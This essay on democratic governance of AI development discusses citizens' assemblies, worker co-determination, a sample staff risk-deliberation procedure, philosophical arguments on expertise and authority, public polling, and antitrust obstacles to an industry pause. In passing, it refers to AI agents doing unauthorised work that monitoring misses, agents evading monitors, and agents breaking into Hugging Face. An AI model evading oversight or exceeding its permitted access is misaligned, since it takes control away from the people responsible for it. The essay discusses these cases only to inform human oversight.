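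Several newer forums have used citizens' panels. The Belgian Federal Government chose the members of one by lot during its 2024 presidency of the European Union. The panel met over three weekends, and the organisers surveyed members' attitudes to AI before and after. In Ireland, a jury of 24 people considered AI in healthcare from September to December 2024 and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). A patients' organisation had convened the jury, so no public authority had to act on its call.

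In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers also surveyed 734 people, and the assembly produced 20 proposals. The universities cannot make these proposals law. The centre's summary, *AI, good servant, bad master*, reports widespread use of AI and serious worries about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy.

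An Irish parliamentary committee wants the government to hold a national assembly on AI. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* lists this among 85 recommendations, and the committee repeated it in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Edinburgh, a one-day stakeholder assembly of 99 people led to a similar call for a public voice, described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Because it was a stakeholder assembly, the participants were not a random sample of citizens.

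The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues are broader than the panels. The project regularly asks roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries what they think about AI. Participants can react to each other's answers, but the format is closer to a survey than an assembly. Like the panels, the dialogues are only advisory.

### Giving workers and the public formal power

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes several ways to build such voices into AI companies:

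- Committees of workers could take part in decisions that managers now make alone.
- Employees could hold shares with extra votes. When the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks went public in 2021, its employee shares carried ten times the votes of ordinary ones.
- A council of experts and members of the public, with changing membership, could advise the company, bind it on certain questions or hold a seat on its board.
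- Juries of specialists could score how serious a worrying test result is.
- An outside body could hold a "golden share", which lets it stop the company if it violates its mission in specified ways.

The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees may lack information and that large financial rewards may keep them from acting in the public interest. Shares with extra votes don't remove this conflict of interest, because they give more power to people who gain when the share price rises. A golden share avoids it if the holder has no financial stake in the company, but the holder still needs to learn of a violation in time.

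In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, the Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras (2025) argues that regulators will always know less about AI than the companies do, and learn it later. Workers have this knowledge, but protecting whistleblowers gives them no part in decisions. Ferreras therefore proposes a firm with two chambers, like a parliament, where investors elect one and workers elect the other. Together they would choose the top managers, and major strategic decisions would need a majority in both.

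Ferreras's proposal would give workers more power than they have in large German companies, where they elect half of the supervisory board. Suppose the ten worker representatives on such a board vote against a plan to automate research and the ten shareholder representatives vote for it. The chair, whom the shareholders choose, breaks the tie and the plan passes. Under Ferreras's proposal, the workers' chamber would block it.

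Requiring both chambers to consent, like any chain of approvals, lets through fewer dangerous plans but blocks more safe ones. It adds little protection if both chambers rely on the same report from management.

The effect of a double veto depends on what happens when the chambers disagree. Workers can stop automation if it needs both chambers' approval, but investors can keep research going if it continues until both agree to pause. AI employees may not resist the pursuit of profit as Ferreras expects workers to, since many own valuable shares. OpenAI's staff fought to keep their chief executive in 2023, and a workers' chamber with a say over his dismissal would probably have blocked it.

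### Objections and replies

A company may not have time for a long discussion before it acts. When OpenAI found signs that Astra was unusually dangerous, it could not have waited three weekends for a citizens' panel. But a manager can stop a project at once, and the company can then use a slower discussion to decide whether to restart it. Stopping for a few days does little harm, but stopping for months while rivals continue does a great deal.

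The need for secrecy limits how many people can take part. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking dangerous information, the chance of a leak is 18% with 200 people and 4% with 40, which gives a small random panel an advantage over a vote of all staff. Participants can often judge a risk from test results and failure rates without seeing the instructions for an attack, but they then depend on whoever decides what to leave out.

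Whoever runs a discussion can steer it by choosing the question and the experts and by writing the summary. Meta and Anthropic both sponsored deliberations about their own products, so they had an interest in the answers even if they didn't influence them. People with opposing views can share control of the briefing material, and organisers can publish it so that outsiders can check it. The Belgian panel had an oversight committee. These safeguards don't help if the company never submits the question it least wants answered.

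Citizens' lack of expertise is a stronger objection to their deciding technical questions than to their judging how much risk is acceptable. After a weekend of briefings, a panel will still know far less than a specialist about how a model might evade monitoring. Like a court jury, it can hear specialists disagree and notice which ones cannot answer a question. But in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of argument barely brought specialists and superforecasters closer together, so a weekend of discussion is unlikely to settle their disagreements. Whether the public has a right to take part despite lacking expertise is a separate question.

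### A procedure for staff

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let AI agents run a research programme for six months without a person approving each change. It could combine the methods above as follows. No company has published a test of this sequence, and the group sizes and results in this example are invented.

The organisers first separate the factual question from the value question. They ask, "How likely is it that the agents will do serious unauthorised work that our monitoring misses?" The board decides beforehand to accept a risk of at most 5%. It also decides that the programme will not start if at least 40% of the participants who discuss the evidence finally put the risk above 5%. The organisers keep this 40% quota secret until the end, so that nobody adjusts an estimate to reach it.

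They then draw 80 people at random from the staff who may see the full safety report, leaving out anyone who leads the programme.

1. **Private estimates.** Everyone reads the report and a critique by an outside evaluator, then enters a probability without talking to anyone.
2. **Written reasons.** Each person writes down the evidence that mattered most and anything the report omits. The organisers check the factual claims where they can and send the reasons to all 80, without names or estimates.
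3. **Small groups.** Sixty people meet for an hour in twelve groups of five. Each group mixes people from different teams and keeps managers apart from their own staff. Members begin with facts the others may not know and do not say whether they would start the programme. The other 20 people only read the reasons.
4. **Secret second vote.** All 80 enter a new probability, and the organisers count how many are above 5%.

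Suppose that one engineer reports having seen the monitoring system miss a planted bug, which the safety report did not mention. The 60 people in the groups might then answer like this:

| Estimated risk | People in the first round | People in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4% | 25 | 20 |
| 10% | 12 | 24 |
| 30% | 8 | 10 |
| **Median estimate** | **4%** | **10%** |
| **Share above 5%** | **33%** | **57%** |

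The first round would have let the programme start, but the second stops it. The organisers still need to find out whether evidence or social pressure changed people's minds. A secret ballot cannot show which it was, because people have already heard the discussion when they vote.

If the number above 5% rises from seven to eleven among the 20 people who only read the reasons, that 20-percentage-point increase is almost as large as the 23-point increase in the discussion groups. This would suggest that the written evidence caused most of the change, although four changed minds are too few to be sure. New evidence is also a likely explanation if the 14 additional worried people in the discussion groups come from ten different groups, but if they all come from four, a persuasive speaker in each may be responsible. Because exchanging opinions usually enlarges the first majority, a shift against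 that majority is a better sign that people learned something.

The company should publish the results of both rounds to its staff, including the spread of estimates, so that nobody mistakes a 57% vote for certainty. If reading takes two hours, and writing and the final vote take half an hour each, the procedure uses about 300 hours of staff time. It could finish within three working days, and the programme would not start during that time.

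## Who has the right to decide for the people who bear the risk?

Being the best judge of a danger does not give anyone the right to impose it on others. A well-run staff procedure might estimate the danger of automated AI research accurately, but in the example above, the board alone chose to accept a 5% risk. The people outside the company, who would bear most of that risk, had no say.

### Why expertise is not authority

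The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from "I know best" to "I should decide" the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than a patient whether an operation is worth the risk, but still needs the patient's consent.

Estlund denies that better judgment alone gives anyone authority, meaning the moral power to put other people under a duty to obey. He thinks authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that any list of experts fails this test. Educated people may share biases that do more harm than their education does good, and someone can reasonably object on this ground even if they can't name the biases. Estlund argues that democracy tends to decide better than chance, in a way that nobody can reasonably reject. He doesn't defend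 it on fairness alone, since a coin toss is also fair.

Suppose an evaluator has judged 19 of 20 comparable systems correctly and concludes that AI agents can safely take over a company's research. Her record is a good reason to believe her, but it doesn't give her the right to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking when other people will suffer if she is wrong.

A company has to justify the risk it imposes on the public, even if it gives the public no orders and only runs software on its own computers. Owning a shed doesn't entitle anyone to store explosives in it next to other people's houses. Estlund's argument does apply more directly to a government that orders a company to stop. But a company that defends the risk by saying it understands the technology best has given an incomplete justification, just as an expert would by claiming authority on the basis of expertise.

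### Brennan's case for epistocracy

Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system in which people who know more either rule or have votes that count for more. His argument in *Against Democracy* (2016) avoids Estlund's fallacy because it starts from what incompetent people may not do. If a jury convicted someone without listening to the evidence, most people would say that the state should not enforce the verdict, even if it happened to be correct. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent, good-faith decisions whenever the stakes are high, and that uninformed voters violate this right just as the jury does.

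A referendum on automated AI research would do badly by this standard if most voters didn't know what it was. But company leaders don't clearly meet the standard either. A court would dismiss a juror who stood to gain billions from an acquittal, and Anthropic's founders have billions at stake in the company's shares. Many employees have the same conflict of interest on a smaller scale.

Brennan discusses several forms of epistocracy, including an exam for voters, extra votes for the educated and an expert council with a veto. In another version, everybody votes and takes a short test of basic facts, and statisticians then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had passed. With invented numbers, a vote on whether to allow automated AI research might go like this:

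| | Share of the public | Share who pass the test | Support among those who pass | Support among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI at work | 30% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 70% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

If every vote counts equally, 43.8% support automation and the proposal fails. If only those who pass can vote, it wins with 50.5%, because 22 of every 100 people pass and 15 of those 22 use AI at work. The statisticians instead weight the views of each group's informed members by that group's share of the public, and estimate support at 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 30% = 39%.

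The exam in this example produces the kind of biased electorate that Estlund warns about. The statistical method corrects this bias, but only for differences that the statisticians measured. It also assumes that people who failed would, if they learned more, agree with those in their group who passed. Whoever writes the exam also gains power, since questions about neural networks would select different voters than questions about industrial accidents would.

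### What Landemore and Anderson reply

Hélène Landemore answers Brennan in *Debating Democracy* (2021), a book the two wrote together. She argues that a group's ability to reason matters more than its members' individual scores, and that nobody can know in advance whose knowledge a future problem will require. She would therefore give real power to assemblies of citizens chosen by lot.

Landemore's point about uncertainty doesn't depend on the mathematics behind her earlier work, which doesn't support a yes-or-no vote. If automated AI research led to a wave of cyberattacks on hospitals, a panel of machine learning experts would lack people who know how hospitals cope when their computers fail. Her argument is weaker for a narrow question, such as whether a monitoring system will catch agents that plant bugs, because a company already knows roughly whose knowledge it needs.

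Elizabeth Anderson's *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006) builds on John Dewey's idea that democracy lets a society experiment and learn from its mistakes. People who live with a policy learn things about it that its designers don't know. In one of her examples, community groups that managed local forests in India and Nepal largely excluded women from decisions. Women gathered much of the firewood, so the groups made their rules without the knowledge of the people who used the forests most, and those people found the rules hard to follow.

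Anderson's argument suits decisions that a company can reverse. For example, a company could automate part of its research for a month, publish what went wrong and let outsiders respond before it continued. The argument has much less force if the first serious mistake might be permanent, because nobody, expert or citizen, could then use the feedback.

### The claim of affected people

Many democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Dahl, in *After the Revolution?* (1970), thought this was probably the best general principle for deciding whom to include. The principle counts against letting executives decide, and almost as strongly against staff votes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together had 26,259 employees in July 2026, according to the LinkedIn count that Mowshowitz reproduces. That is about one person in 316,000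 worldwide. A staff vote would share power more widely inside a company, but outsiders still couldn't dismiss the people making the decision.

Staff could also judge the facts perfectly and still choose badly for everyone else. Suppose automated AI research adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for every person, and each would want at least $10,000 to accept it. If success brings each employee $500,000 in share gains and each outsider $2,000 in cheaper goods, an employee has a net gain of $490,000 and an outsider a net loss of $8,000. The staff could vote unanimously to go ahead even though every outsider had good reason to object.

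The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is too broad. Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that if four men propose to the same woman, her decision affects all of them deeply, but none of them should get a vote on it. His example doesn't rule out a narrower principle, that people should have a say when a decision exposes them to serious harm they have a right not to suffer. The suitors have no right to marry her, so this principle gives them no say, but it does cover people who could be killed in an AI-assisted attack.

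Robert Goodin raised another difficulty in a 2007 paper on the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, so nobody can list the affected people beforehand. He concluded that the principle must cover everyone who might be affected, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. That seems absurd for most policies, but a loss of control over AI might harm almost everyone. No institution can hold a worldwide vote. The United States government, which has the most direct power over the leading AI companies, answers to about 4% of the world's people.

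### Could staff object on everyone's behalf?

The best argument for giving staff some power is that outsiders can't object to something they don't know about. A company can automate its research with a model it never releases. According to OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), policymakers have "limited visibility" into progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. In a comment on the July petition, which Mowshowitz also reproduces, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions without the necessary information. Until they have that information, an engineer who sees agents evading their monitors may be the only person able to object in time.

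Some employees already feel this responsibility. Joe Benton wrote in September 2026 that he had left a safety team at Anthropic "to hold AI companies accountable". AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) quotes Benton as saying many safety researchers want to do what is right for the world but feel their companies are trapped in a race.

This argument supports giving staff the power to stop a project, but not the power to approve one. A passer-by who sees a wall about to collapse may keep people away from it, but has no right to decide whether to demolish the building. If staff halt a project for a week, others can still decide whether it should go ahead, but a staff vote to proceed may take that choice away from them. It is also uncertain whether staff would use their power to protect outsiders, since OpenAI's staff used theirs in 2023 to bring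 back their chief executive.

### What company leaders say about public authority

Leaders at both Anthropic and OpenAI say that companies should not settle these questions alone, but they propose different powers for the government. In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He compared frontier models to aircraft, which American regulators must certify. His proposal has three main parts:

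- Qualified third parties would test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government could block or deter the deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- The law would limit this power to those four dangers and include protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

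Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

In its blueprint, published the same month, OpenAI wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" and should go through democratic processes. But the federal body it wants to test models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would only evaluate them and recommend safeguards. Developers would still decide whether to release a model, and could go ahead without penalty if the centre missed its deadline. Amodei's plan would instead give the government a veto.

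The blueprint leaves open how democratic processes would set the pace. That month, OpenAI also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). By September, OpenAI had taken a firmer position on national law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and acknowledged that frontier companies largely set their own rules today.

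Neither plan would clearly let the public stop a company from automating its own research. Amodei wants testers to look for this danger, but he writes about blocking a model's "deployment" or "release" and doesn't say whether that includes use inside the company. OpenAI wants regular outside assessments of internal use, but these would only inform the government. Both companies could give their outside evaluators a binding veto before Congress acts.

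### Do these calls serve the companies that make them?

Critics say that large AI companies want regulation because it would hurt their competitors more. David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, calls the strategy of Anthropic's Dario Amodei "regulatory capture", in which a company shapes rules to protect itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks also considers AI too powerful to centralise and predicted that companies would wait in long queues to get models approved while China raced ahead.

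In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies, not a ten-person start-up, could afford independent testing and compliance with complicated rules. The timing of Anthropic's proposed slowdown has also drawn suspicion. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that the company suggested it days after filing confidentially to go public, and that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

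Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or cover only the most advanced models. Kahn adds that San Francisco's food safety rules may be easier for large chains to follow, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

Exemptions only partly answer the charge that safety rules favor the largest companies. Suppose testing costs $5 million a year. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to spend half of it on testing, but a rule that applies only above $500 million, as some bills do, would exempt it. A challenger with $600 million would pay 0.8% of its revenue, while Anthropic, with annualized revenue of about $65 billion in August, would pay less than 0.01%. As a share of revenue, the burden is about a hundred times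 as heavy for the challenger, the kind of company most likely to threaten the leaders. Start-ups also dispute that revenue thresholds protect them in practice, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

Amodei's motives matter if people are deciding whether to believe him about the danger. They matter much less if independent testers can check his claims, because a rule that helps Anthropic may also protect the public. The accusation of self-interest is better aimed at the details of the rule, such as who sets the tests and who pays for them. It is also a weak reason to leave decisions with the companies, since a company that would bend public rules to its own advantage is unlikely to write better ones in private.

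### What the public says

Most Americans don't want AI companies to make these decisions. In the largest recent survey, which Anthropic (2026) published as the *Anthropic Public Record*, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. It asked whom they trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used:

| Institution | Share who trust it |
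|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

About 71% of respondents thought the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, with 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans agreeing. These answers make it hard for the companies to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to their decisions. They don't by themselves show that the companies lack authority, because Estlund asks what people could reasonably accept, not what they accept now.

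Survey results on the pace of AI depend heavily on the question. Anthropic's survey asked what should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, and let people choose up to three answers. Only 27% chose slowing development for safety, behind legal liability for companies (47%), putting safety before growth (44%) and independent watchdogs with real power (29%). The other 73% didn't necessarily oppose a slowdown, since some may have supported it but preferred three other answers.

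Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between two policies. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. Some people may have chosen the first option to protect their personal data, so the result isn't clear evidence of far more support for slowing down. Neither survey asked about a six-month pause or about letting AI systems do AI research, and both took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

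Anthropic's survey has a margin of error of only 0.6 percentage points, but that accounts for chance in choosing the sample, not for how answers might change if people knew more. Someone answering an online questionnaire gets no briefing, hears no opposing argument and doesn't have to say how long a delay to a medical treatment would be acceptable, or what should happen if China continues developing AI. Familiarity with AI may change some answers more than others. The 2,717 people who used AI every day both at work and at home were markedly less likely to want development slowed or stopped, yet 74% of them wanted government involvement, about the same share as everyone else. They were younger and more educated than average, so their experience with AI may not explain the difference.

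A poll can therefore show that the public rejects a certain kind of decision-maker, but it can't replace a decision. A citizens' assembly gives its members time and information that poll respondents don't get, but it includes far fewer people.

### May companies decide together?

If one company can do little by pausing alone, the obvious solution is for the leading companies to agree on a pause, though that may be illegal in the United States. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on behalf of all paying subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

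The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. The complaint also cites the July petition as an early sign of coordination.

The subscribers object to rival companies deciding together to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if private, self-serving agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. So the suit is about who has the right to decide, as well as the price of a subscription. But its plaintiffs represent only paying customers, and people who have never used a chatbot may have more to lose from a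 disaster than from slower development of Claude.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had explained in June why a joint pause might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons, and a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output. Even a court that did consider the reasons might reject safety as a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public.

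Felstead points out that to work, a pause needs firm commitments, ways for companies to check on each other and penalties for cheating, and that these create the legal risk because they are evidence of an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would tell companies when to pause, would be easier to defend but still risky. Staff votes would face the same difficulty. If employees at four companies each voted to pause regardless of the others, each company could say it had acted alone, but if each vote took effect only once the other three had passed, the result would look much more like an agreement.

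The subscribers still have to show that the companies agreed to something. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel behaviour and a bare claim of conspiracy are not enough. Four leaders can publicly favour a slowdown without promising each other anything. However, Felstead argues that companies may avoid even agreements that judges would eventually allow, because they fear years in court and triple damages if they lose.

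Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Other groups want to protect only some kinds of cooperation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the antitrust agencies in May to give clear legal protection to joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The investment firm a16z (2026), which backs start-ups, supports protection for shared testing and security information. But it wants the agencies to remain highly suspicious when rivals share plans for output and innovation, which they would have to do to make a joint decision about pace.

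Congress could remove most of the legal risk by requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, because companies that stop to comply with a law are not conspiring. The decision would also come from elected representatives, which would partly meet affected people's claim to a say, at least in the United States. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. President Trump has rejected calls for regulation. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing in September that there was "no world" in which he would exempt the companies from antitrust law to let them work together.
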